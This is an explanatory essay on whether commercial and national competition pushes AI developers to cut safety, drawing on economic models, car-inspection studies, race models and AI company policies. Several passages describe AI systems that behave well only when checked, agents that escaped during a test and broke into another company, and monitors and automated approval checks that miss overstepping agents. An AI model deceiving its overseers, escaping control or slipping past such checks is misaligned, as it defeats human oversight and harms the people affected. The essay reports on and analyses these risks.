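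A company might also lose less by being late than it fears. Writers on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, point out that AI products have few network effects, which means they don't become much more useful to each customer as more people join. Rivals also copy advances quickly. The first company to release a product is therefore unlikely to dominate the market for long. This weakens the commercial reason to rush, but a company that expects the winner to dominate will rush anyway. The Lawfare writers also say that talk of a race encourages people to put speed before caution.

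### Reliable enough for whom?

Critch, whose production web scenario depends on companies giving up control, agrees that companies care a great deal about reliability. He had once written that it was roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions to deploy a technology, but in the discussion of the production web he explained that he meant reliability up to a threshold. A company deploys its AI only once the system is reliable enough to maintain or increase the company's competitive advantage. Critch doubts that this threshold will be high enough to keep people safe in a world full of such systems.

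Christiano thought the story contradicted Critch's emphasis on reliability, because the companies in it adopt less robustly aligned AI at their own shareholders' expense. Critch's threshold is a better answer when the harm falls on people outside the company, because the company can then get the reliability it wants and still leave everyone else with too little.

Such harm is an *external cost*, as in Carlsmith's comparison with carbon emissions. Suppose that a company can halve the chance of a serious failure each time it spends another $10 million. It makes sense to keep spending until one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. That point comes when:

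remaining chance of failure = h ÷ (0.69 × L)

Here h is the cost of each halving, L is the loss that the decision-maker would suffer, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a failure would cost the company $1 billion, it will stop reducing the risk when the chance of failure is about 1.4%. But if the failure would also cost other people $99 billion, the total loss is 100 times as large, and the chance ought to be about 0.014%. The company won't spend the additional $66 million or so needed to reach that level, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

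In this example, a company that bears one hundredth of the damage accepts a hundred times the risk, even if it has no rivals. Competition can raise L, because a company has more to lose from an accident when its customers can easily leave, and it then takes more care. But if testing delays a product while rivals are selling theirs, each halving costs more, so h rises and the company takes less care. The effect of competition on safety therefore depends on the industry, and mainly on whether customers notice the danger and suffer from it themselves.

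Courts can close much of the gap by making companies pay for the harm they do to others, but a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example were worth $50 billion, the threat of losing everything would lower the chance of failure to about 0.03%, still twice what it should be. The threat is much weaker for the kind of catastrophe in premise 5, because nobody would be able to collect damages. The owners would suffer too, but their losses would be a tiny part of the total.

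Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy after an accident would be little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and want to prevent it by keeping AI decentralised and making society more resilient.

They also give social media as an example where competition has worked badly. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and TikTok's success put pressure on its rivals to do this more. Critics blame these systems for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. After a car crash, by contrast, people can usually find out whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Carmakers have also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early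 decades people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The routes to catastrophe in the earlier sections mostly resemble social media. If people lose influence a little at a time, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, no single product will have caused it. If a misaligned system behaves well whenever someone might check, as Christiano fears, customers will think it is an excellent product and have no reason to choose a safer one.

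Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI has to prove itself in unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good answer to worries about AI that takes orders too literally, but not about AI that behaves well until it is trusted with important jobs. They consider deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside their systems and use other AI to catch dishonest ones. That may well work if alignment is only moderately hard. But developers would have to pay for these checks, and the market will reward them only if buyers can tell that the checks were done.

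Even expert buyers sometimes can't tell whether a product works. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in Epic's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions are slow to adopt complex AI. But hospitals had already adopted this tool, even though they had every reason to want one that worked.

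The same reasoning applies to countries. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for governments to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. They compare AI to nuclear power, where fear of accidents made many countries build fewer power stations, rather than to nuclear weapons, where there was an arms race. They also see no sign that rivalry has stopped regulation, citing the 700 AI bills that American state legislatures considered in 2024 alone.

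The comparison suits a hospital tool or a delivery robot. It is less reassuring about an AI that escapes and copies itself, because the AI wouldn't stay in the country that built it. Even nuclear accidents can spread fallout across borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though several of the catastrophe scenarios depend on it.

### Lenient garages and safe airlines

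The best evidence against this view comes from car inspections. In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions for the state, and a car that fails needs repairs. Drivers want their cars to pass, even though accurate tests would protect the people who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to examine whether garages with more competitors were more lenient.

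Garages had a financial reason to pass cars that should have failed. The state fixed the price of a vehicle test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less. But most of them also did repairs, which were worth far more. Servicing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

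Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the vehicle's mileage, age, make and model, as well as the year of inspection and neighbourhood. The table shows how much the pass rate rose with each additional rival.

| Group | Rise in pass rate per rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All cars | 0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 |
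| Cars from 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Cars at established garages | 0.07 |
| Cars at garages in their first year | 0.29 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but some of its indicators then stay blank until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two blank indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. If garages with more rivals simply had better mechanics or cars in better condition, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to disappear in newer cars.

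Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that had no customers to lose, because they belonged to city governments, universities, utilities and similar bodies and tested only their own vehicles. Pass rates at these garages didn't rise when there were more garages nearby, and if anything they fell. The lack of an effect for luxury cars also fits the explanation that competing garages passed more cars to keep customers, because luxury car owners were less likely to switch garages.

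New garages responded most strongly to competition. They also had the most to fear from losing customers, since 40% of them closed within a year. But new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, by almost one percentage point. By the study's figures, a new garage would become more lenient than an established one only once it had about five rivals nearby.

Competition had a real but small effect. About 7% of cars failed, so an extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Earlier studies, mostly of an older type of test, had estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. This suggests that most of the cheating had little to do with having a rival within 0.2 miles. The study may understate the effect of competition, though, because a garage with no rival that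 close could still lose customers to one a mile away.

In 2010 the state tried to address the problem with nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars that the new rules should have put at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. Regulation may therefore achieve much less than it appears to if the inspectors depend on the people they inspect.

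AI companies could end up in a similar position. A developer that can choose and pay its own outside testers is rather like a driver choosing a garage. Many users will also want an AI that bends rules for them, just as drivers want a lenient inspector. Unlike the garages, though, AI companies can compete on price and quality, so they don't need to rely on leniency to win customers.

*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, however, reports that companies under more competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. They are also more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals. The post concludes that competition effectively deters misconduct.

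These findings don't necessarily conflict. They are what one would expect if competition improves safety when failures hurt a company's customers or staff, but worsens it when they hurt outsiders. An employer whose workers get hurt may lose skilled staff, pay compensation and face a scandal. When a garage passes a polluting car, the garage and the driver both gain, while the pollution harms strangers who will never know which car caused it.

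Airlines are a more hopeful case. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978 but kept its safety rules, so airlines have competed hard on price under strict supervision. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, writes that the risk of dying on a US airline was almost zero over the previous five years. This shows that intense price competition doesn't have to destroy safety, though not that competition made flying safe. Higgins attributes the safety to data and cooperation.

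Airlines also became safe partly by learning from crashes. By Higgins's figures, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. The industry could learn from each crash because it survived and could make later flights safer. AI companies can also learn from small failures, but not from a failure that permanently ends human control. Strict regulation also did not prevent the competitive pressure on Boeing that preceded the two 737 MAX crashes.

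### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

Customers punish AI companies for faults they can see. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users too much. The company acted within days, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But anyone can notice flattery in an ordinary conversation, unlike hidden aims.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* questions whether the alignment methods that make products better are well suited to preventing a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic will naturally work on those methods, because their products have to attract customers and can expose them to lawsuits. The methods might be well suited to both purposes if the techniques that stop a model from lying about a spreadsheet also stop it from lying to its developers about its aims, but sales figures are unlikely to show whether they do.

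OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities, shows how a rival's behaviour can affect a company's standards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

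The link with competition is explicit, because the clause makes a rival's release the condition for relaxing safeguards. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever weakened a safeguard for this reason. The reasoning also makes sense for a single company, since one more dangerous system may add little risk if people can already use another. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy would work well here, because a regulator that stopped the first release would also remove the other developers' reason to relax their safeguards.

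According to *Competition*, a Frontier Voices web page about rivalry between the leading AI companies, Anthropic dropped the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. Frontier Voices treats the change as a sign that companies weaken their commitments under pressure. The change alone can't confirm this interpretation, because a company might also abandon a pledge that its own safety staff had come to think was badly designed.

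Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years. If customers had been willing to pay for such a promise, the company would have had a strong commercial reason to keep it. This suggests that the market rewards well-behaved products more than it rewards a willingness to stop making them, although one company's decision isn't much evidence.

Governments are customers too, and they may not want the safest supplier. Frontier Voices recounts that the US Department of War blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Seventy OpenAI employees signed an open letter of solidarity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but he made a deal with the department that same week.

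Frontier Voices also says that OpenAI got terms that the department had refused to offer Anthropic, so OpenAI may not have undercut Anthropic by giving up the limits that Anthropic was defending. The episode is clearer evidence that a powerful customer can punish a company for insisting on restrictions. It isn't a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which excludes military AI, but it does show that the exclusion is a large one.

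The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the risks of AI to come mainly from deployment, where customers, courts and regulators can respond. The agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, before customers had a chance to reject the product. Lawsuits and bad publicity can still make a developer more careful next time.

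In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against "extraordinary" measures, such as restricting which models companies may release, when governments could strengthen society's defences instead. They pointed out that controls on nuclear weapons are partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but that AI has no equivalent and a hostile state can catch up with the leading models within months.

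However, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that governments had been reluctant to invest in these defences, which they blamed partly on the US federal government's slowness to adapt. This seriously weakens the claim that regulators will reward safety, because the historical races they described ended only after governments acted. They warned that policymakers who failed to do the ordinary work might later be forced into the extraordinary measures.

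Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore less relaxed about risk than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) describe where defenders of the view could agree with people who expect much faster and more dangerous progress. They accept that alignment is unsolved and that training alone can't make AI safe. They want independent audits, more openness from developers, and rules that keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. The rules on critical systems would make premise 5 much harder to satisfy, but a company whose rivals had already handed such systems over to AI would have a commercial reason to oppose them.

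## How much safety costs and how fast competition punishes the cost

Customers and regulators reward some safety, but premise 2 assumes that part of it remains a real cost, and much depends on how large that cost is. Christiano thinks it is tiny unless alignment proves hard. By his estimates, the pressures in Critch's production web would be too weak to displace human values over any period worth worrying about. Critch thinks coordination adds its own high cost, because people who want to preserve human values must reach agreements with others who could undercut them.

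### A small handicap over a long period

In an example Christiano gave Critch, people on average save 99% of their income and one group saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that group's share of the world has fallen by about half.

He didn't show his calculation, and the loss is even smaller if we assume that wealth's growth rate is proportional to the savings rate. The group's wealth then grows at 95/99 of everyone else's rate, or about 4% more slowly. By the time the others are 10,000 times as rich, the group is about 6,900 times as rich, so it keeps about 69% of its original share.

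The same reasoning works for any safety cost that slows growth. Suppose that safety reduces a careful company's growth rate by a fraction d, and that its rivals grow by a factor G. The careful company then grows by a factor of G to the power 1 − d, and its size relative to its rivals changes by a factor of:

G^(1−d) ÷ G = G^(−d)

| Growth rate lost to safety (d) | Relative share left after 10-fold growth | Relative share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth needed to halve the share |
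|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 91% | 69% | 34 million-fold |
| 0.25 | 56% | 10% | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1% | 4-fold |

The formula doesn't include the number of years, so the careful company loses the same share whether the economy grows 10,000-fold in over 300 years, at 3% a year, or in about 13 years, by doubling annually.

Christiano and Critch could both accept this formula and still disagree, because they have different values of d in mind. If d is 0.04, a careful company can ignore the problem for centuries of ordinary growth, but if d is 0.5, it loses half its relative position by the time its rivals have quadrupled in size.

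A company's d can also be larger than the share of revenue it spends on safety. If a company would otherwise reinvest a profit of 20% of revenue, spending 1% of revenue on safety reduces its investment by a twentieth. Its d is then about 0.05 if growth depends on how much it reinvests.

### What the formula leaves out

In a winner-take-all market, a company that is slightly behind at the wrong moment may get nothing, whatever its long-run growth rate.

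War can also transfer property much faster than differences in savings rates do. Christiano thought the most obvious ways competition would do harm were fighting between blocs with different savings rates, or a race into space without secure property rights. A careful country that keeps 69% of its old share is still rich, but it may be less able to defend itself.

Christiano pointed out that taxes typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the amounts in his example. Low-tax countries might gradually attract the savers, but he expected this to happen even more slowly.

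A careful company can catch up by copying its rivals' technology without giving up its safeguards. But people may also copy the careless practices, as the second of Critch's two cultures does. The careful side might then keep its whole share of the world but stop being careful. In the Price equation, this would be change during copying, which the share formula leaves out because it covers only selection.

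### Supporting people and consulting them

Christiano supported his claim with an older argument by Carl Shulman, who imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first need not lose, because it can expand as fast as it can until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then start spending resources on happiness.

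Its probes would have to carry some extra instructions. Shulman suggested that these might slow them by only one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. The expansion of space puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the delay can build up, although even a delay this small would eventually matter in an endless universe.

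The plan depends on the probes still following their instructions billions of years later. Shulman thought that error-correcting codes would make copying mistakes far rarer than mutations are in animals. One reader worried that the civilisation might have to use everything it captured for defence. The main limitation for the argument about AI is that Shulman assumes the machines already do what their makers want. He makes a good case that caring about people requires little sacrifice once alignment has succeeded, but he doesn't address how much sacrifice it takes to achieve alignment.

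People alive during a takeoff can't wait until space colonization is finished to eat, but the cost of supporting them soon becomes small relative to the economy. At $10,000 each, supporting eight billion people would cost $80 trillion a year. That is about 60% of a $130 trillion world economy, but about 0.006% of an economy 10,000 times as large.

A fixed sum also sets a country back less than a fixed percentage. Suppose a country spends 5% of its present income on supporting people, never raises the amount, and reinvests the rest. It ends up about 5% behind a rival that reinvests everything, and the gap stops growing because the later payments are trivial compared with its growing income. If the support took 60% of its income at the start, it would end up about 60% behind. This gives some support to Critch's view that the early part of a takeoff is the dangerous part.

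Consulting people slows work in a different way, because it takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to check each piece of an AI's work. If the AI takes eight hours to produce each piece, checking takes up 2% of the total time. That share rises to 50% if a later model takes ten minutes, and to 91% if it takes one minute. If growth depended directly on speed, d would rise from 0.02 to 0.91 even though nobody had become more cautious.

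Companies can avoid much of the burden of consultation by checking only important decisions or by reviewing the work afterwards. They can also rely on the AI to know when to ask, which is safe only if it is well aligned. In Critch's scenario, boards drop their check-ins to keep up with rivals. Christiano thought that an AI that serves its owners only when they check every day is already misaligned. The burden of consultation therefore depends partly on how well alignment has gone. If alignment is moderately hard, companies need more consultation just as it becomes burdensome.

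### What safety training and monitoring cost

Researchers have measured some of the performance that models lose when developers train them to be safe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer responses. One set of responses contained long reasoning, and the other a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions.

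| Version of the model | Questions answered correctly | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe by this measure but worse at answering questions than before it learned to reason. Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers teach reasoning first and safety second. However, they counted a broad range of requests as harmful, including one for a Spanish swear word.

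*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing and safety, warns against assuming that making a model safer must reduce its capability, because the studies behind that assumption measure different things. Later results support this warning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it calculates one change that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning.

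One training method raised the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 44 to 93, while its average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. One more wrong answer on the smallest test, which has 30 questions, would lower that average by about as much. Five other training methods reduced the average test score to between 60.0 and 63.5. A model twice the size became safer with no loss on these tests.

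The model also wrongly refused more harmless requests that were chosen to look suspicious. The refusal rate rose from about 5% to 22% with extra training to prevent such refusals, and to 48% without it. Annoying customers this way may hurt a company selling the model as much as a lower test score would.

Monitoring has become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that stop people from extracting dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. The first version added 23.7% to compute costs. About a year later, a new version added roughly 1% and wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. It screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute, and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

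If the cost of computing directly reduced growth, a company using the first version would keep 17% of its relative share after 10,000-fold growth, while a company using the second would keep 91%. This is encouraging for Christiano's side, because engineers removed nearly all of a substantial safety cost without any treaty or regulation.

Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning can also require extra computing and slightly reduce ability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this a "monitorability tax". It arises when developers replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which is nearly as capable and whose reasoning reveals more about what it is doing. The paper's comparison left out how much longer users would have to wait, which could be the biggest disadvantage for a company whose rivals answer at once.

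Developers are also most likely to use the safety methods that require them to give up the least. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about its own technique, which adds artificial examples to a model's early training data and has only a marginal effect on ability. The low figures measured so far may therefore reflect which methods survive in a competitive industry. None of them measures how much developers would have to give up to make a system want what its overseers want when it is cleverer than they are, and Christiano's optimism depends on that amount being small.

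### Who still approves what agents do

The best data on human oversight comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. Until August 2026, users had to approve commands and file changes by default, although they could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of those sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

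Anthropic interpreted this as a gradual build-up of trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Trusting the agent more would be a reasonable response to that improvement.

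Other explanations are possible. People who go on to use the agent hundreds of times may have been more relaxed about it from the start, and they may interrupt more because they give it harder work. Approval also becomes impractical on long jobs. With other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

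Later evidence points to fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but the decline during a session is hard to explain as trust the agent had earned.

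Nobody asked these users whether they were worried about competitors. But human review does slow work in a way that competition could punish, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes it as the bottleneck once the agent works for hours or in several sessions at once. Business customers who let an automated check replace their approval completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). If the check caused the whole difference, a company that insisted on human approval would produce a fifth less than one that used the check. With a d of 0.2, its relative share would halve by the time its rivals had grown 32-fold. The real effect may be much smaller, because the most productive teams may have adopted the check first.

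The agent's longest stretches of independent work lengthened until early January 2026 and then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggested that the user base had grown and that people had returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If the second suggestion is right, people gave the agent the most freedom when no rival was pressing them, which counts against competition as the main explanation. Overall, the data most strongly supports fatigue and convenience, with earned trust playing some part. Competition may well add to the pressure, but we can't tell from these figures whether workers fear falling behind or are tired of clicking.

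In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, itself an AI model, the default for most individual and team plans. The check would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, so replacing human approval with it may have made ordinary accidents less likely while also saving time. If so, the safer option was also faster, and competition would not have punished it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's results.

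For people who carefully reviewed each request, the change is "arguably a regression", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic designed the check mainly to catch honest mistakes and excessive eagerness, and had not seen an agent pursue goals of its own in practice. If an agent did, the check would protect users only if the AI doing the checking didn't share that flaw, and in Christiano's scenarios it does.

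## Models of races in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how much safety competitors would give up in a winner-take-all race to develop AI. Later models change its assumptions, and some give quite different results.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, so taking precautions slows a team down. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

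A team values a successful AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. The teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the team behind can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The team behind compares two values:

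- overtaking: s − Δ
- letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking is better if s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ ÷ e without being overtaken, or choose total safety if its lead is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the team behind could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would give the team behind an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. With an enmity of 1, the leader would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. A team with no rival would choose total safety and run no risk, so disaster in this model requires competition.

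### Teams, information and skill

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If µ is 1, the largest possible lead in capability equals the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

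| Enmity | µ | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls as capability becomes more important, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

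Ignorance is safest in this model, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to take risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). States that learn about their rivals may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they find they are close. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. On balance, they found that openness is safer than secrecy except in very decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

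In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. A slow takeoff would probably be less decisive, so openness may help more than the model implies.

### Safer technology and cheaper precautions

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. Each can wait until it understands a technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

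In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the strongest version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states can be content to wait, and they deploy a weaker version if the one behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the strongest version immediately. With the other settings unchanged, reducing the danger of each deployment from 21% to 16% would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. They call this effect *risk compensation*.

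Further safety improvements help once both states are deploying the strongest version. If each deployment carried a 6% risk, the overall risk would be about 6%. Safety research also starts to help sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals take the greatest risks anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it instead.

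The older model assumes that disaster is certain when a team takes no precautions. If we change that assumption, the same effect appears. The lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Chance of disaster with no precautions | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster in the race |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 8% |

At 90%, the team behind is more willing to gamble, so the leader has to cut its precautions by enough to outweigh the improvement. But the leader never has to cut them below 0.2, because its head start keeps it in front even if its rival takes no precautions, so only a small improvement can backfire.

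Reducing how much precautions slow progress works better than making the technology slightly less dangerous. If precautions slow progress half as much, the same lead allows twice as much safety. The leader in the original example would choose 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. The falling overhead of monitoring, as with Anthropic's filters, therefore helps even in an intense race.

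Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the older model about close races. A state that is behind may gamble on crude technology if its enmity toward its rival is strong and it has a fair chance of winning that way. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the race becomes less dangerous. If its enmity is only moderate, or it is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

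### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who say that slowing down is too risky for any competitor often describe AI as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, illustrates it with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each cell gives your payoff and then your rival's.

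| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **You build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, then supposes that building AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each side loses 10, no matter who built it.

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
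| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now each side does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together and who otherwise settle for rabbits. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, but mutual racing is worse for both.

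With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side would build even if the other did. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* leaves out the cost of building and gives a simpler threshold:

chance of disaster at which restraint becomes stable = W ÷ (W + D)

Here W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the question is whether to build when the rival does not. One reader pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

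Restraint can also be stable when the risk falls only on the unsafe team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues model a population of teams in which safe development costs more and takes longer, while unsafe development can end in a setback. Suppose the prize outweighs everything else, equally fast teams share it, and a slower team gets nothing. Against a safe rival, a safe team gets half the prize, while an unsafe team gets all of it unless it has a setback, so skipping safety is the better choice if the chance of a setback is below 50%. Above 50% the game is a stag hunt, in which each team does best by matching its rival. If teams copy whoever does best, a mostly safe population can then stay that way, as will a mostly unsafe one. A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), adds a chance that customers discover unsafe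 practices and reject the product, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

A stag hunt can still end in a race if the two sides don't trust each other. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a contest between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, because it risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. With Grace's payoffs, it would need to be more than 80% sure. This threshold matters more than whether the game is called a stag hunt, and nobody knows the threshold for the United States and China.

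Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where a frightened state would race. In their example, the United States believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as loss of control. It therefore goes ahead, but it might hold back if it had good evidence that China was doing the same.

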